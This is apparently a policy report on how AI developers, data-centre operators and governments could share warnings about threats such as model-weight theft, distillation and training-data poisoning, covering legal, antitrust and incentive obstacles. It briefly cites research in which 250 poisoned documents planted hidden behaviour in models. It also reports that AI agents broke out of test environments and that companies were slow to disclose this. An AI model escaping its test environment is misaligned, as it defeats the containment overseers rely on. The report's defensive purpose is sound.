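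Indicators work best against attackers who reuse their tools. Criminals often do, because setting up new servers and programs takes time. A state intelligence service can use a new server for every target, so a list of old addresses is of little use against it. Descriptions of an intruder's behaviour, such as splitting a large file into pieces and sending them out at night, stay useful for longer, but software can't search for behaviour as easily as for an address.

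### The precedents in banking and electricity

The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up such bodies. It is a non-profit that charges members dues according to their size. It began with American firms but now reports members in more than 75 countries, which shows that an American sharing body can include foreign companies. However, payments connect banks, which gives them an unusually strong reason to help one another that AI developers lack. In 2016, for example, thieves used the systems of Bangladesh's central bank to take $81 million from its account in New York.

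The best-known test of FS-ISAC began in September 2012, when attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. They moved from one group of banks to another over several months. The banks exchanged details of the attacks through FS-ISAC, so those hit later could prepare their filters. American prosecutors eventually charged seven Iranians and counted 46 victims, most of them financial companies. The sharing almost certainly helped, but nobody can tell how much.

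The electricity sector's centre, E-ISAC, also dates from 1999. It is part of NERC, the grid's standards body, which funds most of it through charges to the industry. Utilities in the United States and Canada therefore don't have to decide each year whether membership is worth the money. NERC also fines utilities, which could discourage them from reporting their own weaknesses, so it bars the centre's staff from passing members' reports to its enforcement staff.

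E-ISAC lets many American utilities benefit from classified intelligence without seeing it. In a voluntary programme with the US Department of Energy, sensors at the edge of a utility's network send traffic data to a national laboratory. Analysts there compare the data with classified information and warn the utility if they find a match. A foreign data centre could in theory use the same arrangement, but the host state would have to let it send traffic records to another country's government.

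A sharing body can also learn from victims outside its membership. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. About three months later, E-ISAC and the SANS Institute, an American training organisation, published an account of each step the attackers took, so North American utilities could check whether the same steps would work against them. The account came soon enough to improve defences, but too late to catch an intruder who was already inside a network.

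Neither ISAC's record shows how many attacks its warnings prevented. Comparing members with other firms would be misleading, because companies that join tend to have better security teams. Banks keep paying their dues, which suggests they find the service useful, but a member can benefit without sharing any information. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has had this problem with its free automated exchange. The inspector general of its parent department found that the number of threat indicators in the exchange fell by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

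### What exists for AI

| Arrangement | Whom it mainly protects | What passes through it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Companies that build, supply or use AI | Voluntary reports of incidents and weaknesses | Available as guidance, with no membership body of its own |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Its member developers | Signs of distillation, and other threats to advanced models | Operating in private |
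| AI-ISAC, proposed in July 2025 | AI developers and the essential services that use AI | Threat intelligence | A draft plan in February; no public launch since |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Essential services and other software users | Software flaws that AI systems find | Operating; members unnamed |

The first three are meant to help AI developers deal with attacks on their own systems, and the fourth helps everyone else cope with what AI can do.

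### Bodies that protect AI developers

The voluntary playbook explains how companies can report AI incidents to CISA and what CISA may do with the information. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners shaped it through two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. A developer that finds an intruder can follow the playbook to alert the government, but any warning to other developers then depends on what CISA decides to share.

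CISA has also lost some of its standing. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive described its workforce as depleted, though the agency was trying to hire. In October, President Trump announced a new AI task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Geller found that public discussion of the task force still left out CISA, and experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

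The Frontier Model Forum is the only known place where leading developers exchange warnings directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

The best evidence of what they share concerns distillation. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cited unnamed sources saying the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies weren't sure how much competition law allowed them to share, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI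 distillation threat*.

Rivals probably find it easier to discuss distillation than a break-in, because a company can report suspicious customers without revealing much about its own defences, whereas reporting a stolen password means admitting a failure. The exchange is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the Forum's members would tell one another about an attempt to steal their model weights. Gekker and colleagues find gaps in the Forum's participation, its depth on security and its routine exchange of operational warnings.

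An AI-ISAC was supposed to fill these gaps. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to create one with CAISI (the AI centre at NIST) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo with several options was circulating within the government and that he knew of no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also wanted a design good enough that the industry wouldn't later set up its own parallel group, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

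The delay may be due to the ISAC's unusual scope. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. A hospital that uses a chatbot needs warnings about fraud and faulty software, while an AI developer needs to know which intelligence service is trying to recruit its engineers. An ISAC that admitted both would have to withhold some of its most useful information from most members.

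Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend a narrower version, in which developers and national security agencies would share intelligence in both directions. Their main concern is tampering with models. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of various sizes. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites, so a poisoned page could reach several of them at once. If the first developer to notice the page sent the others a fingerprint of it, they could remove it from their data before their next training run. This may be the case where rival developers have most to gain from sharing, because they are exposed to the same poisoned pages.

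Two other efforts could change the AI-ISAC's purpose. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that called for the government to designate AI as a critical sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services. On 12 November, the president's task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If those standards specify what developers must share but not with whom, the AI-ISAC would be the obvious recipient.

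### Warnings about flaws that AI finds

Advanced models can find weaknesses in software faster than people can fix them. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for these weaknesses with help from CISA, the National Security Agency and other officials. Companies take part voluntarily. On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun taking in reports of flaws.

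Without coordination, ten companies might scan the same program and send its maker ten reports of the same flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to divide up the scanning and merge duplicates. According to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, engineers from industry and government then confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work on a fix. The findings reach software makers through VINCE, a platform that CISA already used for this purpose.

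Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle does not handle reports of attacks in progress, which companies should still send through existing channels. A developer that caught someone copying its weights would therefore have to report it elsewhere. The June order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the clearinghouse it creates deals only with software flaws.

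Data centres should still benefit indirectly, because they run much of the same software as banks and hospitals. A flaw in a common operating system could let an intruder into any of them, so a faster fix protects model weights too. Gold Eagle will help less with the specialised software that connects AI chips unless someone scans it.

It is hard to judge how well the clearinghouse is working. Gold reported that the White House declined to name the companies involved. It is also unclear what kinds of organizations belong. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that the group included developers of open-source AI models, while the White House's statement mentions open-source software partners, which could be quite different. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions unresolved.

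Private groups also warn the users of technology rather than its developers. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has nearly 50 member companies in sectors such as energy, finance and communications. In November 2026 it added chief executives from six more sectors and published advice on preparing for AI-driven attacks, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The alliance exchanges information with existing ISACs, so if an AI-ISAC existed, it could pass on that center's warnings too.

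### Who can join from abroad

Governments have cooperated across borders mostly by publishing advice. In November 2023, the British and American cyber agencies issued guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 16 other countries endorsed. The Five Eyes agencies followed in April 2024 with guidance on running AI systems securely, including a recommendation to isolate the storage that holds model weights. Later joint publications covered AI in industrial control systems and the use of AI agents. This advice is public, but it covers general good practice and contains no warnings about particular intruders.

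The same agencies sometimes publish indicators too. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries described how Chinese state hackers had been breaking into telecoms and other networks since at least 2021, and listed addresses and techniques that defenders could search for. Governments can agree on a detailed public warning, but it may reach victims years after the attack began. Attackers also learn from the warning which of their tools no longer work.

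A foreign operator has few ways to get warnings sooner. The Frontier Model Forum is for companies that develop advanced models, so a firm that only runs data centres would not qualify. The White House describes the infrastructure companies in Gold Eagle as American. A foreign software maker can still receive a report about a flaw in its own product, since the reporting platform is open to software makers abroad. International partners helped write CISA's playbook, but that doesn't entitle them to American warnings.

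The proposed AI-ISAC could admit foreign companies, as FS-ISAC does, though the Action Plan describes it as serving American critical infrastructure. Excluding the operators that host American models abroad would be a mistake, since they may be the first to see an attack. The ISAC could limit what they receive by sending them indicators without identifying the source or the victim, and by reserving its discussions of foreign intelligence services for developers and cleared staff. An operator with close ties to a suspect government might receive only warnings about criminals.

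Host states could join through an arrangement between governments. Pax Silica's proposed working group on AI security could agree on common labels and name a contact in each country who is available at night. This would be a modest start, but no state would have to hand over secrets.

### How highly experts rank sharing

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked one proposal for sharing information second in importance and another sixth in cost-effectiveness. The study later merged the two proposals.

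| Original proposal | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Better organisations for sharing, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Government intelligence ranked second in importance, only 0.14 points behind a national deterrence strategy. The reporting protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. An ISAC ranked seventh in importance, and its cost-effectiveness score was about a seventh of the protocols' score. Gekker and colleagues still suggest a dedicated organisation to bring all these functions together. Their scores better support starting with secret briefings and a common reporting form, which don't need a new institution.

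The scores are too rough to support fine distinctions between proposals. Fourteen workshop participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the study converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. If all 14 scored a proposal, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points. Two such changes would have lifted the ISAC proposal from seventh to first. The cost-effectiveness scores are even rougher. They divide importance by effort, which seven other experts estimated, and by one plus the number of similar projects already under way. The study could count only public projects, so it may have missed private exchanges between companies.

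According to their disclosure, three of the study's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security for developers and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. Another author helped found Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists red-team testing, audits, standards and public-private partnerships as recommendations that could increase Irregular's sales. It does not list information sharing. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with these interests in mind. The conflict of interest is therefore less of a concern for the ranking of information sharing than the size of the panel is.

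### One warning from Abu Dhabi to a rival

Suppose an intruder steals a technician's password at a data centre in Abu Dhabi and installs a program that tries to send model weights to a rented server in a third country. A limit on outbound data sets off an alarm. The operator now has three things that other companies could search for: the server's address, the program's fingerprint and its pattern of behaviour. The delays below are illustrative.

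| Who decides | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's security staff | Is this an attack or a fault? | 6 hours |
| Operator's managers | What do we tell the developer? | 18 hours |
| Developer's security staff and lawyers | Do we warn our rivals, and how much do we admit? | 2 days |
| Host state | May evidence of a crime on our territory leave the country? | 3 days |
| Sharing body's analysts | Is the indicator reliable, what do we remove and which label does it get? | 4 hours |
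| Rival developer | Does anything match, and do we cut off the machine? | 2 hours |

The warning takes 150 hours, or just over six days, and people spend five of those days deciding whether to send it, so faster software would hardly help. Real delays may be longer. CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and that outside researchers found some of the cases first.

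Whether six days is too long depends on the rival's own defences. If the intruder starts copying half a terabyte of the rival's weights at the first alarm, the theft takes about 14 hours at 10 megabytes per second and ends more than five days before the warning arrives. If the rival caps outbound data at 16 kilobytes per second, the intruder has less than 2 per cent of the weights when the warning arrives. Tight caps on outbound data therefore make sharing much more valuable.

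The developer, operator and host state can also remove most of the delay by agreeing in advance that the operator will send the address and fingerprint to the sharing body as soon as it confirms an attack. The message would leave out the names of the victim and the site. The three slowest steps would then apply only to the full account, and the address and fingerprint would reach the rival in about 12 hours, just before even the fast theft finished.

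This agreement is least reliable if the host state's own intelligence service is behind the attack, because that service could order the operator to stay silent. The developer should therefore keep its own records outside the country, such as a log of every request for the keys to the weights. A record of an unusual request is weaker evidence than a copy of the intruder's program, but the developer could share it without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi.

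## Removing the obstacles to sharing

In the Abu Dhabi example, people spent five of the six days deciding whether to send a warning. A lawyer may hesitate because she fears a lawsuit, an engineer because he would be helping a rival, and an intelligence officer because the warning could expose a source. These concerns need different remedies, since a law that protects against lawsuits would not protect the officer's source.

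### Liability

Suppose a developer warns 500 companies about a server that an intruder used, and all of them block it. The server belongs to an innocent hosting firm, which loses its customers and sues the developer. The developer's lawyers may well advise it to keep quiet next time. A safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a firm from liability for information it shares in good faith, should change that advice.

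The main American safe harbour is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Companies may share information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government, and the Act protects them from liability for doing so under its rules.
- This sharing does not expose them to antitrust liability.
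- A company may let another firm monitor and secure its systems.
- The information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements.
- Companies must remove personal information before they share.
- Federal agencies must have procedures for sharing what they know, including classified information.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that officials cannot use shared information against a company in regulatory proceedings. The protection from lawsuits is strongest when a company shares through the channels the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has designated.

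The Act protects companies from liability for sharing information about a breach, but not for the breach itself. If thieves take customers' records because an operator failed to secure its systems, the customers can still sue over that failure. A company that fears those lawsuits more than one from the hosting firm still has a reason to tell as few people as possible about the breach.

Some of the Act's definitions are also dated. The Congressional Research Service notes that they don't specifically address AI or explicitly cover operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. A data centre's cooling runs on such systems, so the Act may protect a warning about an attempt to overheat the chips less clearly than one about a stolen password. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber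 information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks. Such an argument may succeed in court, but a company lawyer who has to work it out before approving a warning will probably delay it.

### A safe harbour that keeps expiring

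Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It then let the protections lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Each lapse ended with a short extension, and the second extension ran to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act doesn't protect what they share in that time.

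A long renewal of the Act has support from both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to ban officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act to 2035 without that ban.

The House of Representatives tried another route, the annual defence bill. It passed its version on 22 July 2026, and Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035. The section would also add a definition of AI and require the government to keep the ability to share threat indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep the section. But the Senate's defence bill had stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46. That dispute was about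 the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not information sharing, but it held up the Act's extension as well.

The November elections left little time to pass the defence bill in the current Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers in the next one. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He told reporters that the text might come out that weekend (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). As of 3 December, the extension to 2035 had not become law, and the Act was still due to expire on 11 December.

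The uncertainty probably matters most for organisations that don't exist yet, such as an ISAC for AI. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the law's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting. The founders of an AI ISAC could partly protect themselves by contract, with each member promising not to sue another over an honest mistake in a warning. But this would be a poor substitute for the law, because the contract would not bind the innocent hosting firm.

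### Antitrust

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to boycott someone. Developers that share information about attackers have to be sure they are doing none of these things. The companies that exchange signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum were unsure how much the law allowed.

The 2015 Act exempts the sharing of threat information from antitrust law, but does not permit boycotts or the exchange of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. An intruder's server address is clearly safe to share. Information about distillation is harder to share because the suspects are customers. A list of accounts that have sent millions of odd questions is evidence of an attack, but it is also a customer list, and an agreement to close all the accounts could look like a boycott.

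Developers can reduce this risk by exchanging patterns of behaviour instead of names, and by deciding independently whether to close an account. They can also describe their plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The Electric Power Research Institute received a favourable letter in 2000 for a plan to exchange cyber security information. A similar letter on distillation would cost developers little and wouldn't require an act of Congress.

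### Are the legal barriers a myth?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks they are. It cites a joint statement in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission distinguish technical threat data from commercially sensitive information such as prices. It argues that companies don't share because government clearing houses give them nothing timely and useful in return. It opposes renewing the 2015 Act and objects to the new federal clearing house for software flaws.

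Its main evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, the free exchange that CISA runs under the Act. The Internet Governance Project credits its figures to inspector-general and interagency reports:

- The number of participants has fallen by 65 per cent since 2020, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. That implies about 300 at the peak.
- The volume of indicators rose in 2024, but one private platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one.
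- Recipients often ignore the indicators because they lack the context needed to act on them safely.

These figures fit the earlier collapse in indicators, which the DHS inspector general traced partly to the loss of one federal agency's contributions. The exchange seems to depend on one or two large contributors. If the platform that supplies 89 per cent of the public collection left, almost all of it would disappear, regardless of liability law. The volume of indicators is therefore a poor measure of how well the legal protection works.

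The Act was in force throughout the decline between 2020 and 2024, so legal protection alone isn't enough to make companies take part. But the decline doesn't show that companies would share as much without protection, because the Act also covers warnings that companies send one another directly or through an ISAC, which need not pass through the government's exchange. CNAS credits the Act with giving companies the confidence to share and says that it "demonstrably strengthened" American defences. Both this view and the opposing one depend on a guess about what companies would have done without the law.

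The two lapses are the closest thing to an experiment, and Daniel's observation that little changed supports the sceptics. However, one lapse lasted only six weeks and the other a few days, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protection. One of Peters' bills would have made it retroactive. Existing members also had contracts and working relationships that didn't expire with the law. Companies could react differently if the protection ended permanently.

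GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. One of the report's 16 policy options is long-term liability protection. The experts' view is evidence against the "myth", but it is opinion, not a record of how companies behave, and companies have a strong incentive to ask for immunity that requires nothing of them in return.

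The legal risk is probably small for ordinary technical indicators, which companies have exchanged for decades, and larger for distillation, where technical and commercial information overlap. Congress can renew the Act, but renewal alone may not fix the government's exchange, which needs better information and more contributors.

The Internet Governance Project favors helping defenders directly. Its template is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave security partners access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own software. That approach works well for flaws, because a company can search its own code without help from its rivals. But a developer can't use even the best model to find out that an intruder has just attacked a competitor.

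### Trade secrets and private meetings

Besides the attacker's address, a warning can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a developer reports which program an intruder altered, rivals may learn what software it uses for training. The amount of data the intruder tried to copy could help them estimate the size of the model. Developers can leave most of these details out of a first warning, but the analysts who compare attacks need some of them. The sharing body should therefore require its analysts to keep the details secret and bar them from working for any member for some time after they leave.

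Companies also worry that secrets they share with the government will become public. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, though officials can withhold trade secrets. State laws differ, and CISA (2024) warns that some do not explicitly protect information about critical infrastructure. A report that a federal agency could withhold might therefore become public if a state agency also had a copy. The 2015 Act prevents this for threat information, as long as it is in force.

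Officials and companies also need to discuss weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. From 2006 they did this in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). American law normally makes federal advisory committees meet in public, but DHS exempted CIPAC. The Trump administration closed it in March 2025. In July 2026 DHS published the notice that created its successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

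| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Councils | Mainly one for each of 16 critical sectors, with a government counterpart | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
| Choice of members | Industry councils chose their own, subject to government recognition | CISA approves members and leaders, and can appoint more |
| Exemption from the open-meeting law | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on ethics, records and membership lists | In the charter | Left for later bylaws |
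| Protection from lawsuits | None in the 2022 charter | None in the founding notice |
| Duration | Two years at a time | Two years, which DHS can extend |

Industry groups complain that the new council lacks its predecessor's legal protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* calls liability protection the feature that industry valued most, and WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* makes the same objection. But the predecessor's charter, DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), contains no clause on liability or antitrust. It told members to mark information protected by other laws, such as threat indicators. The protection that executives remember probably came from those laws or from meeting in private. Believing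 that the council protected them may still have made executives speak more freely, and DHS could restore some of that confidence by stating in the bylaws which existing laws protect what members say.

The change in who controls membership is more substantial. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, says in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* that CISA now has authority over who takes part. He wants consistent procedures so that a seat doesn't depend on an administration's favor. This matters particularly to AI developers because in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and a company in a dispute like that might wonder whether it would keep its seat.

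The wider choice of councils could help data centres. Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that data centre operators and cloud providers serve several sectors but had no obvious place in the old structure. An industry council could give them one. Murray has an interest in the new council's success because she now runs a cross-sector organisation that hopes to support it, but her point about data centres is sound.

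### Fear of regulators, and a lesson from aviation

A company that reports a break-in to the government also reveals that its own defences failed. The 2015 Act forbids officials to use shared threat information in enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but lets them use it when writing new security rules. A developer's warning therefore could not lead to a fine, but it could contribute to a rule that costs the developer more than a fine would.

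Compulsory reporting would mean that companies lose less by warning each other about incidents, because they would have to tell the government anyway. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. AI isn't one of the 16 critical sectors, though some developers and operators may count as information technology companies. Companies that are covered may tell the government only what the form requires.

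Aviation offers a gentler model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its staff remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the pilot. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. If it learns about the mistake in another way, it will still waive the penalty, on four conditions:

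- The pilot sent in the report within ten days.
- The mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, many about events that nobody else would have noticed. The total doesn't measure how many accidents the scheme has prevented, or even how common each mistake is, because pilots choose what to report. But the FAA gives up very little by granting immunity, because without the reports it would not have known about most of the mistakes it now leaves unpunished.

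A version for shared compute could work much the same way. Developers and operators would report to a body with no power to punish them, and regulators would waive penalties for unintentional security failures that a company reported within a few days. An operator that knowingly rented chips to a barred customer would get no protection. The American bureau that licenses chip exports already treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty. The waiver should cover only regulators' penalties, because companies would have less reason to prevent breaches if it also took away victims' right to compensation.

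AI differs from aviation in two important ways. NASA publishes its reports after removing the names, but a public database of security failures would help attackers. NASA can also hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are too few leading AI developers for anonymity to work, so immunity matters more. The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed by House Republicans, would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

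### Classified sources and clearances

An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service plans to break into a particular data centre because it has read that service's messages. If it warns the operator and the operator changes every lock, the foreign service may realise that someone is reading its messages and change its codes. The agency then loses a source that might have prevented ten later attacks. Its reluctance to warn the operator is often reasonable, even when it seriously harms the operator.

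When a warning is classified, officials usually remove the source from it or give someone at the company a security clearance to read it. Gekker and colleagues also want vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Clearances take months, so companies need to apply for them well before they expect an attack.

Someone with a clearance can hear a secret but may not be able to act on it. For example, if only the head of security has one, she can't explain to her engineers why they should spend the night searching for a particular program. CIPAC's charter required a council chair who did not want a top-level clearance to name a cleared deputy with authority to make decisions. Developers could adopt this rule and always keep a cleared person with that authority on duty. They could also agree with the government on a list of requests, such as blocking an address or suspending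 an account, that they will carry out without asking for a reason.

Foreign nationals are harder to include. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to top secret information. So the engineer who best understands a threatened system may not be allowed to hear about the threat. Adapted vetting would help the company decide whether to trust that engineer with the weights, but the engineer would still need the government's permission to see its intelligence. The practical answer is to make as many warnings as possible usable by people without clearances.

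Foreign companies face a further barrier because a company must itself be approved to hold American secrets, and only companies organised under American law are eligible. An American subsidiary with a foreign owner must show that the owner cannot access the secrets. An operator based in Abu Dhabi would therefore get classified American warnings through its own government, if an agreement between the two governments allowed it. This route is slow, and it's useless when the warning is about that government.

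Even the 2015 Act may not fully cover sharing with such an operator. Its definition of a private entity excludes foreign powers, which include organisations that a foreign government directs and controls. A state-backed operator such as Saudi Arabia's Humain might be excluded, depending on how much the state controls it in practice. If it is, the Act might not protect an American developer that warned its own foreign operator about an intruder. Congress could remove the doubt by covering operators that host American models under an export licence. Until then, the developer should put the right to send warnings in the contract.

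### Free-riding

Even a developer with no legal worries might prefer to receive warnings without sending any. Suppose two developers each have a useful warning. A developer that sends its warning loses 2, in staff time and risk, and the recipient gains 5. The table shows the result for the first developer.

| | The rival shares | The rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer shares** | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
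| **The developer stays silent** | 5 | 0 |

The developer gets 2 more by staying silent than by sharing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so if they meet only once, neither shares and both get 0, though both would get 3 if both shared.

Sharing can be the better choice for each developer if the two expect to meet again. Suppose that each shares until the other refuses once, and then neither shares again. Let *d* be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. A developer that always shares gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). One that refuses gets 5 now and nothing later. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5, so *d* must be at least 0.4. If a safe harbour reduces what a developer loses by sharing from 2 to 1, each round of mutual sharing is worth 4, and *d* only has to be at least 0.2.

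*d* depends on a developer's patience and the chance of a next round. If a developer values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, but sees only a 40 per cent chance that the sharing body will survive until then, *d* is 0.36. Sharing would then continue at a cost of 1 but fail at a cost of 2. A law that might expire next month discourages sharing because it raises the expected cost and makes the next round less certain.

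The model assumes that each developer can see when the other refuses to share. In practice, a developer can hide a refusal by saying it had nothing to report. If the other developer discovers refusals only some of the time, sharing requires a higher *d*.

| Chance of discovering a refusal | Lowest *d* if sharing costs 2 | Lowest *d* if sharing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.40 | 0.20 |
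| 50 per cent | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 10 per cent | 0.87 | 0.71 |

When refusals to share are very hard to detect, a safe harbour still helps, but sharing lasts only if developers value the future highly. Checking whether developers share may then help more than giving them immunity. An independent auditor who already reviews a developer's security could compare its incident records with the warnings it sent, and tell the sharing body only whether the two matched.

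Ending all sharing after one refusal is also very harsh, because a lawyer's delay can look like a refusal. If the penalty is only one missed round, the lowest *d* rises from 0.4 to 0.67 when the cost is 2, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 when the cost is 1. By lowering the cost, a safe harbour therefore also makes it easier for the developers to forgive mistakes.

Economists have published more detailed models. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing lets firms reach a given level of security for less money, but that each firm is tempted to free-ride unless it is rewarded for contributing. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more in more competitive industries. Hausken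 (2007), in *Information Sharing Among Firms and Cyber Attacks*, found that firms share more the more they depend on each other's security, and share nothing if they don't depend on it.

These models are all theoretical and predate today's AI developers. Hausken's result seems the most useful here because it distinguishes between cases that developers treat differently. Rivals may lose nothing when thieves steal one company's weights, but two developers that rent space from the same operator, or collect training data from the same websites, are exposed to the same attack. A new sharing body should therefore start with threats to shared suppliers and data.

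Competition can also make developers lose more by sharing. If helping the rival takes away another 2 in competitive advantage, the developer's total loss is 4 and *d* has to be at least 0.8. If the total loss is more than 5, sharing leaves both developers worse off, and they won't keep doing it however patient they are. A government could encourage sharing by making it a condition of something that developers already want, such as classified briefings. This would work better than paying for each report, which would encourage companies to send worthless ones.

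### Conflicting duties across borders

A safe harbour protects a company only from the law of the state that grants it. An American developer that follows the 2015 Act could still break European competition law, and an act of Congress does not protect an operator in the Gulf from the law of its own country. The host state may also treat evidence of a break-in as part of a criminal investigation and forbid the operator from sending it abroad.

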